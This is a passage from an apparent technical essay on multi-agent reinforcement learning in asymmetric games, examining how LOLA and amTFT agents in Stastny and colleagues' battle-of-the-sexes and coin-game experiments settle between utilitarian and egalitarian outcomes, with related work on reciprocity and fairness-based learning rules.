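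The Nash product also selects no solo coins, whereas it selected alternation in the asymmetric battle of the sexes. The product rises only if one player's percentage gain is larger than the other's percentage loss. Blue's first solo coin adds 6% to Blue's total and takes 10% from Red's. If a cooperation coin gave payoffs of 9 and 3 instead, Blue's first solo coin would add about 17% to Blue's total and still take 10% from Red's, and the Nash product would select some solo coins. The Nash outcome in this game therefore depends on how unequal the cooperation coin's payoffs are.

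The Kalai-Smorodinsky function gives an outcome between the two extremes. Red could get at most 75, by also grabbing all five red disagreement coins, and Blue could get at most 65 in the same way. The agents' totals match this 75:65 ratio when Blue takes about 1.2 of every ten solo coins, which gives Red roughly 61.8 and Blue roughly 53.5.

Which outcome the inequity-averse function selects depends on the size of its penalty. In the simplest form, the penalty is a constant β times the gap between the final totals. Each of the first two solo coins lowers the sum by 4 and narrows the gap by 10, so the function selects two solo coins if β is above 0.4 and none if it is below. Stastny and colleagues instead penalise the gap between running totals in which older rewards gradually fade, so the timing of the solo coins also matters. Without the fading, the running gap averages 4 points if Blue takes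 the solo coins on the fifth and tenth pickups, but 8 points if Blue saves both for the end.

### Walking and waiting

On a real board, some pickups take longer than others. On a three-by-three board with wrapping edges, an agent is on average 4/3 moves from a coin on a random cell. After taking a cooperation coin, both agents stand on the same cell, so they can reach the next one together. If Blue has just taken a solo coin, the two usually start from different cells and one has to wait. When both start on independent random cells, the later one arrives after about 1.7 moves on average. Red can therefore lose somewhat more from a solo coin than the 7 points in the table, and the fairest number of solo coins depends on the board's layout as well as the rewards.

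Delay also weakens threats. In a repeated matrix game, a player can retaliate against a defection in the next round, but on the grid, several moves may pass before an agent has anything to withhold. With a discount factor of 0.96, a loss five steps away counts for about 82% of its size.

Movement also makes behaviour harder to interpret. Two routes to the same coin may be equally short, and a step to the left may be the start of a grab or just a detour. In the original game, Lerer and Peysakhovich tested a strategy that cooperates until the partner makes a move its own cooperative policy would not have made, and then defects permanently. When this strategy was paired with a copy of itself, harmless differences in route were enough to trigger defection. It scored 2 points on average, the same as outright defectors, while unconditional cooperators scored 68.

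### When a fair claim looks like defection

Lerer and Peysakhovich's remedy was to judge a partner by what it gains. Their method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, first trains one pair of policies to maximise the sum of both rewards and another pair to act selfishly. During play, the agent follows its cooperative policy and keeps a running account of its partner's excess gains, called the debit. Each step adds

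D = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a*),

where s is the state of the board, a is the partner's actual move, a* is the move the cooperative policy prescribes, and Q is the reward the partner can expect from then on if both agents cooperate afterwards. A detour that costs nobody anything adds about zero. Once the debit passes a threshold, the agent switches to its selfish policy for long enough that the partner should lose more than it gained, and then goes back to cooperating. Agents using this method scored 63 with each other, close to the 68 of unconditional cooperators.

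The method requires a definition of what the partner should have done. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that all cooperative policies are compatible and divide the total in the same way. They recognise that without this assumption the agents would also have to decide how to split the gains, a problem they leave outside the paper's scope. They also say that a designer could replace the sum with another objective and keep the rest of the method. The assumption is harmless in the original coin game, but in the asymmetric game two designers can follow this advice, choose different objectives and produce agents that punish behaviour the other agent treats as cooperative.

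Suppose Red's designer trains for the largest total and Blue's designer trains for equal totals. When Blue takes its first solo coin, it earns 8 instead of the 5 it would be expected to earn under Red's cooperative policy, so Red records a debit of 3. Red would record the same debit if Blue were purely greedy. Stastny and colleagues observed this confusion in their own agents, which punished some of the other agent's moves as defection even though those moves served an impartial welfare function.

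Their punishment was also harsher than in the original method, because the punishing agent tries to minimise the other's reward. If the disagreement coin on the board is red, Red can leave it and stay away from the cooperation coin. Blue then has nothing to collect and no new coins appear, so both agents earn zero for as long as Red waits. In the example, Blue loses 5 points from one missed pickup, more than the 3 it gains by taking a solo coin. If Red punishes each of Blue's two solo coins, the ten turns have six cooperation coins, two solo coins and two turns with no pickup. Red ends with 42 and Blue with 46. Blue would have had 50 if it had never taken a solo coin, and Red would have had 56 if it had not punished Blue.

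The same method responds differently in the asymmetric battle of the sexes. If row expects both players at B and column goes to S, column earns 0 instead of 1. The debit is −1, so row sees nothing to punish, and the two can keep going to different concerts indefinitely. Agents with conflicting standards fail in both games, but in the coin game one of them may punish the other for cheating.

Unlike in the matrix game, it also matters which agent follows which standard. If Red accepts equal totals and Blue wants the largest sum, Blue never uses the solo coins that Red would have allowed. They finish with 70 and 50, perhaps after some waiting, and neither has a reason to punish the other. The agents clash seriously when the better-paid one wants the largest sum and the worse-paid one wants equal totals.

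Red may be able to tell a fair claim from greed by watching Blue for longer. Red learns little when Blue takes solo coins, because both fair and greedy agents take them. It learns more when Blue leaves blue disagreement coins alone. A fully greedy Blue would take all five in the example, so leaving even one is good evidence of some restraint. But if Red punishes Blue for taking the first solo coin, it may never see that evidence.

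A moderately greedy Blue is harder to detect. Suppose it takes three of every five blue disagreement coins instead of two, and chooses them at random. Red would need to see about 65 blue disagreement coins, or roughly 130 pickups, to tell these rates apart with a 5% chance of error either way. Stastny and colleagues' coin-game episodes lasted 40 or 100 steps, too short for that many pickups even at one per step. An agent that claimed its solo coins on a fixed schedule would be easier to recognise, provided the other agent knew the schedule.

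Even with a perfect count, the two designers could disagree about what Blue is entitled to. If Red's designer thinks that a point for Blue is worth 1.4 points for Red, then 70 points for Red and 50 for Blue are already equal shares, and the first solo coin gives Blue more than an equal share. Blue's designer, who takes the points at face value, sees the same coin as a step towards equality.

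## What trained policies settle on

Stastny and colleagues trained agents in both asymmetric games with two methods. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), each agent tries to raise only its own reward, without being told how to share the gains from cooperation. In amTFT(w), a generalisation of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the designer picks a welfare function w and trains both players' policies to maximise it. Training with LOLA can therefore show which outcome agents reach without a prescribed welfare function, while training with amTFT(w) can show whether they learn to maximise the chosen one. Self-play is the natural test of both methods because the two policies have already had the chance to settle on an outcome during training.

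### How LOLA learns

Let θ1 and θ2 be the parameters of the two players' policies, and let V1 and V2 be their expected discounted rewards. An ordinary learner moves θ1 in the direction that raises V1 fastest, treating θ2 as fixed. Foerster and colleagues call this a naive learner. Two naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting.

A LOLA agent assumes instead that the other player is about to take one naive learning step, and it looks for the update that will pay best after that step. To a first approximation, the update is

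θ1 ← θ1 + δ ∇₁V1 + δη (∇₂V1)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V2

where ∇₁ and ∇₂ are rates of change with respect to θ1 and θ2, δ is the size of the agent's own step, and η is the size it assumes for the other player's step. The parts work as follows:

- δ ∇₁V1 is the naive learner's step.
- ∇₂V1 measures how much player one would gain from each possible change in player two's policy.
- ∇₁∇₂V2 measures how a change in player one's policy would redirect player two's learning.

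Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) adds a term to player one's update that moves it towards policies that will lead player two to learn behaviour useful to player one. Researchers call this opponent shaping. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, player one gains if player two cooperates more, and player two learns to cooperate more if player one's cooperation depends on player two's. Foerster and colleagues found that two LOLA agents learned to play roughly tit-for-tat, cooperating after the other cooperated and defecting after the other defected.

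A single round of the asymmetric battle of the sexes shows how the formula works when the players prefer different outcomes. Suppose row plays B with probability r and column plays B with probability q. The naive part of the update is 6q − 2 for row and 3r − 2 for column, and the shaping part is 3η(6r − 2) for row and 6η(3q − 2) for column. If both probabilities start at one half, row's update is 1 + 3η, which pushes it towards B, and column's is −0.5 − 3η, which pushes it towards S. Shaping therefore pushes each player harder towards its own preferred action, which at first makes them more likely to choose different actions. Training on the repeated game is more complicated because the policies can react to earlier rounds, but the formula is the same, and it includes neither the players' total payoff nor the gap between their payoffs. Stastny and colleagues assigned LOLA policies to welfare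 functions only afterwards, according to the payoffs the policies produced.

Shaping can also help the player who is offered less. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) applied LOLA to an ultimatum game in which a proposer offers to split $10 either 5–5 or 8–2, and a responder can reject the unequal offer, leaving both with nothing. A naive responder always learns to accept more often, since $2 is better than nothing. A LOLA responder that assumes the proposer takes large enough learning steps sometimes learns to accept less often, because the threat of rejection teaches the proposer to offer an equal split. With Stable Opponent Shaping, a later variant that limits the shaping term, the responder never learned to accept less often.

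### How amTFT(w) learns

While the cooperative policies train, both players maximize the same welfare function, w, instead of the summed rewards that Lerer and Peysakhovich used, so the problem is equivalent to one learner controlling both players. Self-play with amTFT(w) therefore mainly tests whether that learner found the maximum of w. Punishment should rarely matter in self-play, since neither policy was trained to depart from the plan they learned together.

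Stastny and colleagues had to change how the agents detect defection, because simulating long continuations of the game made the debit so noisy that agents detected defections that had not happened. The modified agents compared only the immediate reward from the partner's actual move with the immediate reward from the cooperative move. They still simulated play 20 steps ahead to set the length of a punishment.

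For w, they used the plain sum and an inequity-averse welfare function:

w = V1 + V2 − β E|e1 − e2|

Here, E denotes an average over possible courses of play, β is the weight of the penalty, and e1 and e2 are running totals of the players' rewards. Each round, the old total shrinks and the new reward is added on top:

e(t) = γλ e(t − 1) + r(t)

The discount factor γ and the parameter λ together set how quickly old rewards fade.

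When only the current round counts (λ = 0), always meeting at B scores 5 − 3β per round, because the total is 5 and the gap is 3. Always meeting at S scores 4, because the total is 4 and there is no gap. So (2, 2) scores higher than (4, 1) when 5 − 3β < 4, or β > 1/3.

If the players choose B in a share p of the rounds, the score is 4 + (1 − 3β)p. The best p is 1 when β is below 1/3 and 0 when β is above 1/3. At β = 1/3, every p gives the same score, so no value of β makes alternation the only best choice.

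A longer memory lowers the threshold but doesn't change this pattern. Row never earns less than column in a round, so the running gap can build up but never reverse. If γλ is 0.9 and the penalty applies to the running totals every round, always playing B makes the gap approach 30, and the function switches to (2, 2) at β = 1/30.

In their March draft, Stastny and colleagues used a version with separate weights for a lead by player one and a lead by player two. They say they chose the two welfare functions largely for convenience, not because either has especially compelling normative properties. Standard reinforcement learning needs a reward for each step, and both functions can be written in that form, while the product of the players' payoffs cannot. As a result, amTFT(w) agents in the matrix game aimed only at the two ends of the line of efficient outcomes.

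### Self-play in the matrix game

The March draft reports 40 LOLA training runs in the repeated asymmetric battle of the sexes. Almost all ended close to one of three payoff pairs, (4, 1), (3, 1.5) or (2, 2), and the average was (2.69, 1.34).

The three clusters arise because the policies could remember only the previous round. Two players with such short memories can play B every time, play S every time, or switch after each round. They cannot reliably repeat a cycle of two Bs and one S, because after both play B the next move is sometimes B and sometimes S, and they cannot tell which from the previous round. They could randomise, but they would do so independently and often choose different actions. The cluster at (3, 1.5) coincides with the Nash outcome, but alternation was also the only intermediate pattern the policies could follow without wasting rounds, so the cluster is weak evidence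 that LOLA favours the Nash product.

The average payoffs also determine how often the players met at each concert. Row earns 3 more than column when they meet at B and the same as column otherwise, so the share of rounds in which they met at B is the average payoff gap divided by 3. The remaining payoff must come from meetings at S. This table applies that calculation to the March results, with amTFT(w) also averaged over 40 runs.

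| Method | Row's average | Column's average | Both at B | Both at S | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | 2.69 | 1.34 | about 45% | about 45% | about 10% |
| amTFT, utilitarian | 3.97 | 1.01 | about 99% | about 1% | under 1% |
| amTFT, inequity-averse | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

LOLA's average payoffs show no lean towards equality. Row earned twice as much as column, the same ratio as in perfect alternation, and both earned about a tenth less than (3, 1.5) because the players failed to coordinate in about a tenth of the rounds. But 40 runs are too few to rule out a modest lean. If most runs ended at one extreme or the other, a true split of 60 to 40 in favour of S could easily produce an average this even.

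The average also does not show that the agents usually alternated, because forty pairs that all took turns would give the same ratio as twenty that always played B and twenty that always played S. Stastny and colleagues plot the individual runs but do not count how many fell in each cluster.

*The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) shows that evenly shared average rewards can hide very poor turn-taking. Its agents use Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, and compete for a single prize. An agent gets the full prize only if it reaches it alone. Measures of how evenly the agents shared the rewards were often above 0.9 out of 1, yet the agents took turns less regularly than agents that moved at random. On one measure, learners with no memory of earlier episodes fell short of random play by 20% with two agents and by 92% with ten. The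 game has different payoffs and the agents did not shape each other's learning, so the result is weak evidence of how often LOLA finds alternation. It is still a good reason to check the order of play before describing an even average as turn-taking.

### The runs that Stastny and colleagues discarded

In the amTFT(w) rows of the table, each welfare function produces its own optimum, but this did not happen in every training run. In an appendix to the November paper, Stastny and colleagues say that utilitarian training in the asymmetric battle of the sexes, which explicitly aims to maximise the total payoff, sometimes produced the egalitarian outcome, S, and that they discarded the policy when this happened. The appendix mentions no runs in which inequity-averse training produced the utilitarian outcome, B.

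This is the most direct sign of a lean towards equality in the matrix game, but the paper doesn't report how often runs were discarded. One run in fifty would suggest an occasional accident, while one in three would mean that the training method was unreliable. The rate can't be worked out from the March averages. The draft reports an average of 3.97 for row across the 40 utilitarian runs, but if even one of them had ended at (2, 2), the average could not have been above 3.95. Either none of those runs failed this way or the average leaves the failures out, and the draft does not state which.

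Discarding them made sense because the paper mainly aimed to find out what happens when agents with different welfare functions meet, and a policy labelled utilitarian that plays S would blur that comparison. But the published average covers only the utilitarian policies that worked, so it doesn't show what utilitarian training tends to produce. If a quarter of all runs had ended at S, for example, the full average would have been about (3.5, 1.25).

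The choice of training settings introduces a similar bias. Stastny and colleagues tuned hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) by hand and by systematic trial, and kept those whose self-play results came closest to the optimum of each welfare function. With less careful tuning, utilitarian training might have missed its target more often. They released their code and the settings for each run, so another group could repeat the training without the filter and count the failures.

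### Self-play in the coin game

In the asymmetric coin game, LOLA mainly generated policies associated with an egalitarian welfare function, according to the same appendix. Some of these were slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome than the rest, and Stastny and colleagues labelled them "utilitarian" so that they could compare two groups. The label is relative and does not mean that the agents took the cooperation coin every time. A reader who sees only the chart labels could easily think that LOLA had split between two distinct outcomes, as it did in the matrix game.

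Stastny and colleagues plot their results but do not state how many policies were egalitarian or what their average payoffs were. The size of the payoffs matters because an equal split is egalitarian only if it gives the worse-off player as much as possible. In the earlier example with rewards of 7 and 5, two fully greedy agents earned 4 each per pickup, while the egalitarian outcome gave each agent 5.6.

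They also dropped the runs in which neither agent became competent at picking up any of the coins. This filter is more ordinary, since agents that cannot collect coins reveal nothing about how they would share them. However, "mainly egalitarian" therefore describes only the runs where learning succeeded, and the paper does not report how many failed.

It is tempting to conclude that something about the coin game makes LOLA favour equality. The two LOLA experiments differed in several other ways, though:

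| | Matrix game | Coin game |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | a small table of probabilities | a neural network with memory |
| Learning signal | exact, from a formula | estimated from sampled play |
| Discount factor | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Memory | the previous round | potentially the whole episode |

In the coin game, the discount factor reduced the weight of a reward five steps away to 59% of its size, instead of 82%, so the agents had less incentive to avoid later retaliation. Their longer memory, however, allowed them to follow a schedule such as one solo coin in every five pickups.

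The form of the policy could matter just as much. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) applied one LOLA update to each of two neural networks that had the same architecture and identical behaviour but different weights. The updated policies behaved very differently. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA learned tit-for-tat when the policy was a table of probabilities, but often ended in unconditional defection when it was a neural network. Even rewriting the table in different coordinates, which leaves the set of possible policies unchanged, stopped LOLA from learning tit-for-tat.

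The outcome LOLA reaches therefore depends partly on how the policy is represented. A fair comparison of the two games would use the same kind of network, discount factor and method of estimating the learning signal in both, but Stastny and colleagues did not run one. They did use neural networks with memory for amTFT(w) in both games, but the appendix reports the shift from the utilitarian to the egalitarian outcome only for the matrix game.

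The 2021 work supports a lean towards equality in some settings, but not a general rule. LOLA clearly leans that way in the coin game, and utilitarian amTFT(w) occasionally does in the matrix game, but LOLA's averages in the matrix game show no such lean. Almost all the evidence for the lean is in a few sentences of an appendix that explain how policies were prepared for other comparisons. Deliberate exaggeration is therefore unlikely, but none of the experiments was designed to measure the lean.

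### Little later work on the same question

Neither 2021 game seems to have a published replication, and recent research on opponent shaping has mostly used games in which the equal outcome also has the largest total. The tournament in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* is a recent and broad example. It covers the repeated prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies, Chicken, Stag Hunt and the ordinary coin game, with variants of LOLA among the entrants in the four matrix games. In its version of Chicken, two players who both swerve get 3 each, for a total of 6, while a player who drives straight at one who swerves gets 4 and leaves the other with 1, for a total of 5. In Stag Hunt, the best outcome pays 4 to each player, and in matching pennies the total is always zero. No game in the set forces a choice between a larger total and equal shares, so the results can't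 show whether the policies favour either.

The tournament shows that shaping does not inherently lead to equal shares. The new method it introduces, which learns its own update rule, steered a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma into cooperating in 92.9% of rounds by the end, while itself cooperating in only 16.4%. When two copies of the method met, they cooperated in 93.4% of rounds. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) found similarly one-sided results with language models. It tested the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and one other repeated game, and in one result the shaping agent averaged 2.98 per step against its opponent's 1.01. Equal payoffs in self-play may therefore depend a good deal on both sides being equally able to shape each other.

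Games with several rival equilibria are also harder for these methods. Hutter studied LOLA and Stable Opponent Shaping in agents that could predict each other's moves. The agents reliably learned to cooperate in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, where each player wants the other to swerve, they found it much harder to reach a mutually good outcome. When both tried to influence each other, both could end up driving straight, the worst result for each. Chicken is symmetric, so this test does not show what the agents would do if the efficient outcomes gave them unequal payoffs.

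The closest later experiment is the coin game in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, where one agent's coins appear far more often than the other's. Training on the agents' collective reward, a utilitarian goal, gave the favoured agent higher returns, with no sign of the shift towards equality that Stastny and colleagues saw in some of their runs. An equal result required the favoured agent to leave coins for the other.

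Kim and Sycara, who wrote the paper, had to change the learning rule to get more equal returns. When an agent's own interest conflicts with the group's, their method prioritizes whichever currently has the lower expected return. An agent that earns less than the group average therefore stops making sacrifices for the group until it catches up. They prove that the gap between individual and average returns shrinks to zero, provided that such conflicts keep recurring during training. But neither agent in that game needs the other's help to pick up a coin, and the method does not use opponent shaping, so the experiment cannot confirm or refute LOLA's result in the asymmetric coin game.

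## Why learning can favour equal outcomes

No study has isolated why LOLA mostly settles on equal outcomes in the asymmetric coin game, or why utilitarian amTFT(w) sometimes does in the matrix game. Simple gradient learning might tend toward equal outcomes on its own, the agent with the lower payoff might hold out for a larger share, or equal outcomes might be easier to learn. Designers can also build a preference for equality into an agent. This cannot explain the 2021 results, because LOLA and utilitarian amTFT(w) have no such preference, but experiments with agents that do have one show how it affects outcomes.

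### Plain gradient learning

The simplest learner takes small steps in whatever direction raises its own payoff fastest. For a single round of the asymmetric battle of the sexes, a short calculation, which does not come from Stastny and colleagues, shows where two such learners end up. If row plays B with probability r and column plays B with probability q, their expected payoffs are

- row: 4rq + 2(1 − r)(1 − q)
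- column: rq + 2(1 − r)(1 − q)

Row's payoff changes with r at the rate 6q − 2, and column's payoff changes with q at the rate 3r − 2. Both rates are zero at r = 2/3 and q = 1/3, the equilibrium where the players randomise independently. That point is unstable, and almost every pair of learners moves away from it until both always play B or both always play S.

To find the dividing line, let x = r − 2/3 and y = q − 1/3. Then x changes at the rate 6y and y at the rate 3x, so x² − 2y² stays constant during learning. The only paths into the unstable point lie on the line x = −√2·y, which passes through (2/3, 1/3) with a slope of about −0.71 on a graph of q against r. Starting points above this line lead to (4, 1) and those below it lead to (2, 2). If all starting points are equally likely, about 55% of pairs learn (4, 1) and 45% learn (2, 2).

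Before row's payoffs were doubled, the line had a slope of −1 and the split was even. Halving them instead reverses the percentages.

| Row's payoffs | End at B | End at S | Concert with the larger total | Concert with equal payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 45% | 55% | S | B |
| Unchanged | 50% | 50% | neither | neither |
| Doubled | 55% | 45% | B | S |

Plain gradient learning therefore slightly favours the outcome with the larger total, so it doesn't explain why learning can favour equal outcomes. This bias depends entirely on reward scale. Doubling the row player's learning rate has the same effect as doubling that player's payoffs, and rescaling both players' rewards to the same range before training restores the even split.

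Where the learners start matters more. If both start at one half, they end at B, because row moves towards B twice as fast as column moves towards S. Column's probability of playing B falls to about 0.45 and then climbs. But if r starts above 2/3 and q below 1/3, each player already favours their own concert. Row then usually gives way first because it learns faster, and about 65% of these starting points lead to S.

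LOLA's shaping term does not make learning favour equality in this single-round game either. With η = 0.1, about 52% of starting points lead to B. With η above 1/6, two players who start by always choosing their own favourite never change, so both keep earning nothing.

Simulations of repeated games also show no general tendency towards equal shares. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, studied selfish learners that try small random changes to their strategy and keep those that raise their own payoff. One of their games, the hero game, is a symmetric battle of the sexes in which one player gets 3 and the other gets 2 if they meet. More than 99% of selfish pairs reached an efficient outcome, but only 32% reached an equal one. Most of the other pairs settled on the outcome that one player prefers.

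### Holding out for a larger share

An agent with the lower payoff can refuse to cooperate until its share rises. Hutter found that LOLA responders in an ultimatum game learned to refuse an 8–2 split. The proposer in this game gains by switching to 5–5 only if the responder accepts 8–2 less than five times in eight, because the unequal offer then earns the proposer less than 5 on average.

The threat also works better on a proposer whose probability of offering 5–5 is not yet close to 0 or 1. Each probability in Hutter's game is an S-shaped function of a parameter, so near 0 or 1 a change in the parameter barely changes the probability. Suppose the responder accepts 8–2 half the time and η is 1. Under the first-order LOLA formula, the responder learns to refuse 8–2 more often if the proposer offers 5–5 half the time, but to accept it more often if the proposer offers 5–5 only one time in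 ten.

Tit-for-tat also withholds cooperation, but it does not always equalise payoffs. In a donation game, each player can give up some payoff to give the other a larger benefit. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, analyse an asymmetric example in which X can give up 1 to give Y 3, and Y can give up 1 to give X 2. If both always donate, X nets 1 per round and Y nets 2.

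Suppose X plays tit-for-tat in a very long game. Both players then donate equally often, so Y earns twice as much as X whatever Y does. Dimou and McAvoy call this fairness, meaning that payoffs stay in the same proportion as under full cooperation. For equal payoffs, X must donate only three times for every four donations from Y. If Y always donates, each player then averages 1.25. The total is 2.5, compared with 3 under full cooperation, so the donation game contains the same conflict between equality and total payoff as the battle of the sexes.

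Dimou and McAvoy work out which relationships between the payoffs one player can enforce against any opponent. Their formula for the smallest discount factor at which X can enforce equality is

(b_Y + c_Y) / (b_X + c_X) = (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 3/4

where b is the benefit a player's donation gives the other and c is its cost to the donor. One strategy that works is for X to start by not donating, never donate after Y has failed to, and donate with probability 3/(4γ) after Y has donated, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.96, that probability is about 78%. A selfish Y then does best by always donating, because each donation raises both players' payoffs equally.

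The player with the higher payoff cannot do the same, because the ratio for Y is 4/3 and no discount factor can exceed 1. Proportional fairness is enforceable only in the limit where the players do not discount the future. In this game, equality is therefore easier to enforce than proportionality, and only the player with the lower payoff can enforce it. This is the best theoretical support for the idea that reciprocity causes equal outcomes.

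The formula also applies to the illustrative coin game, in which a cooperation coin gives Red 7 and Blue 5 and a disagreement coin gives its owner 8. If each pickup counts as a round and each agent can see whether the other joined in taking a cooperation coin or grabbed a disagreement coin, Blue can enforce equal payoffs when the discount factor per pickup is at least 0.6. It does so by taking two in five of its disagreement coins while Red always joins, and more if Red starts grabbing. Red earns 5.6 per pickup by joining and only 4 by grabbing. With the discount factor of 0.90 per step that Stastny and colleagues used for LOLA, the agents would need to make a pickup about every four steps to meet this threshold.

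However, Red can hold out too. If both agents hold out and grab their own coins, each earns 4. Red would earn 5.6 by conceding, so it risks losing 1.6 for the chance to earn 7, a gain of 1.4. Blue risks losing 1 for the chance to gain 0.6. Red therefore has more reason to hold out, and with these rewards a long standoff favours the outcome with the larger total. Reciprocity leads to equality only if Blue learns to hold out before Red does, or learns to do it more reliably.

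In the asymmetric battle of the sexes, neither player has this advantage. Row risks 2 to gain 2 by insisting on B, and column risks 1 to gain 1 by insisting on S. Reciprocity therefore predicts that neither outcome is favoured, which fits LOLA's average payoffs in that game. Reciprocity cannot explain why utilitarian amTFT(w) sometimes ends at S, because both policies train to maximise the same total payoff and neither has a reason to hold out.

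For reciprocity to explain the equal outcomes in the coin game, LOLA would have to learn a more lopsided kind than the tit-for-tat it learns in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because simple copying preserves proportions. Stastny and colleagues report their LOLA agents' payoffs in the coin game, but not how each agent responds when the other refuses to cooperate, so we can't tell whether they learned this.

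### What is easier to learn

In the coin game, the actions that make payoffs more equal may also be easier to discover, because an agent can take its own disagreement coins alone but needs the other agent's help to take a cooperation coin.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter early in training. On a three-by-three board, an agent moving at random is on any given cell 1/9 of the time, and two such agents are both on it 1/81 of the time. If the disagreement coin is blue half the time, Blue comes across its own solo coins 4.5 times as often as the two agents meet on a cooperation coin. With the illustrative rewards, solo coins would bring Blue about seven times as much reward as cooperation coins. Both agents would probably learn to collect solo coins before they learn to cooperate.

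Blue also has more reason to keep taking solo coins. When the disagreement coin is its own colour, Blue gives up 3 points by cooperating (5 instead of 8), while Red gives up only 1. If Red stops sooner, Blue goes on taking some solo coins, and the result looks egalitarian although neither agent has held out for a better deal.

This explanation is still a conjecture, but it can be tested. If taking solo coins is just a leftover habit, Red should keep taking some too, and the agents' payoffs should be roughly equal but lower than at the best equal split. To reach the best equal split, Red would have to cooperate every time and Blue would have to take just the right number of solo coins. A count of who took which coins would help tell these cases apart, but Stastny and colleagues did not publish one.

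The matrix game has no solo coins, but ease of learning could still explain the utilitarian runs that ended at S. When both players are at S, the total is 4. If both move to B, it rises to 5, but if only one moves, it drops to 0. Two policies that share a goal but update separately can therefore get stuck at S.

Suppose both agents use plain gradient learning to maximise the total, 5rq + 4(1 − r)(1 − q). The dividing line is now r + q = 8/9, and about 40% of starting points lead to S. If the agents instead maximise an inequity-averse function that counts only the current round, with a penalty weight of 1, B scores 2 and S scores 4. About 22% of starting points then lead to B, and none do once the weight reaches 5/3. Training for the total should therefore miss its target more often than training for equality. This fits with Stastny and colleagues' appendix, where they mention only utilitarian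 failures.

The actual failure rate could be very different, because their amTFT(w) agents used deep Q-learning and explored by taking random actions. Still, the calculation shows that utilitarian training can end in an equal split without any preference for equality, because S is a good outcome that neither policy can improve on alone.

### Preferences built into the learner

McAvoy and colleagues designed a learning rule that pursues both efficiency and equality, which they call fairness-mediated team learning. Each learner has a strategy of five probabilities: one for cooperating in the first round and one for cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. It repeatedly considers a small random change to its strategy. With probability ω, it accepts the change if the players' total payoff would rise. Otherwise, it accepts the change if the gap between their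 payoffs would shrink. The probability depends on the current gap:

ω = exp(−(π₁ − π₂)² / (2σ²))

Here, π₁ and π₂ are the players' current payoffs, and σ sets how much inequality the learner tolerates. With σ = 0.1, the value used for the hero game, the learner always looks for a larger total when the payoffs are equal. It does so 61% of the time when they differ by 0.1, and about 1% of the time when they differ by 0.3.

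McAvoy and colleagues compared pairs of selfish learners with pairs in which one learner used the new rule. The table gives the share of runs that ended close to an efficient outcome and the share that ended close to an equal one.

| Game | Efficient, both selfish | Efficient, one with the new rule | Equal, both selfish | Equal, one with the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (donation game) | 6% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
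| Stag Hunt (first version) | 63% | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Chicken, where mutual cooperation pays most | 25% | 98% | 27% | over 99% |
| Hero game | over 99% | over 99% | 32% | over 99% |

One learner with the new rule was usually enough to get both players to cooperate. If both start by always defecting, their payoffs are equal, so this learner tries to raise the total and sometimes cooperates. Its partner then earns more, so the learner tries to close the gap. Its built-in preference thus leads it to reciprocate, making its cooperation depend on the partner's, and eventually the selfish partner gains by cooperating too.

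The rule must include both the total payoff and the payoff gap. In the donation game, selfish partners exploited learners that maximised only the total. Learners that minimised only the gap reached equal but often low payoffs, and those that combined equality with self-interest did about as badly as purely selfish learners.

In all these games, players can have equal payoffs without lowering the total, so the results do not show what the rule does when equality would lower the total. In the asymmetric battle of the sexes, the outcome would depend heavily on σ. If the learner finds changes that raise the total as often as changes that narrow the gap, it should stay near the point where ω is one half and the gap is about 1.18σ. On the line of efficient outcomes, that gives payoffs of about (2.08, 1.96) if σ is 0.1 and (2.78, 1.61) if σ is 1. McAvoy and colleagues used values of σ from 0.01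 to 1, tuned separately for each game.

They also asked whether the rule would spread if more successful learning rules became more common. In the donation game, it took over once learners had about 60 chances to revise their strategies before the comparison. In the hero game, it had almost no long-run advantage, because selfish pairs already earned the largest total. The asymmetric battle of the sexes would probably be even less favourable to it. If players are equally likely to be row or column, they earn 2.5 on average by always meeting at B and 2 by always meeting at S, so selection on average payoffs would work against equality.

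### When equal is not the same as fair

For asymmetric games, McAvoy and colleagues replaced the payoff gap with a different test: what would happen if the players swapped strategies? The new fairness score is

−½ |π₁(p, q) − π₁(q, p)| − ½ |π₂(p, q) − π₂(q, p)|

where p and q are now the two players' whole strategies. The score is at its maximum, zero, if swapping would leave both payoffs unchanged. Before the swap, the method matches each player's actions by the role they play for that player, so row's choice of B corresponds to column's choice of S, because each is choosing their own favourite.

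They tested this version in a donation game where both players pay 1 to donate, but X's donation is worth 2 to Y and Y's is worth 5 to X. If both always donate, X earns 4 and Y earns 1. Under the swap test, this is perfectly fair because both players do the same thing at the same cost. The revised rule reached fair and optimal outcomes in more than 99% of runs when paired with a selfish learner, from 100,000 random starting points. The original rule also did better than a selfish learner, but it favoured equal payoffs. The best equal split gives each player only 1.5, with Y donating half as often as X.

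The revised rule would not favour (2, 2) in the asymmetric battle of the sexes either. Always meeting at S fails the test, because swapping strategies sends the players to B, which changes row's payoff by 2 and column's by 1. Always meeting at B fails by the same amount. If the players alternate, swapping changes only whose concert comes first, so the long-run payoffs stay at (3, 1.5). A designer can therefore build in a strong concern for fairness and still get unequal payoffs.

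### Loss aversion and taking turns

Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2020), in *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners*, changed the reward and kept the ordinary learning rule. In their game, Battle of the Exes, two agents choose between a high reward and a low one, and both get nothing if they go for the same one. In the simpler version, they commit to a choice in advance, as in the battle of the sexes. In the other, they move through a space and can change direction on the way. The agents use Q-learning and, in the simpler version, know only the outcome of the previous round. Each agent i learns from the adjusted reward

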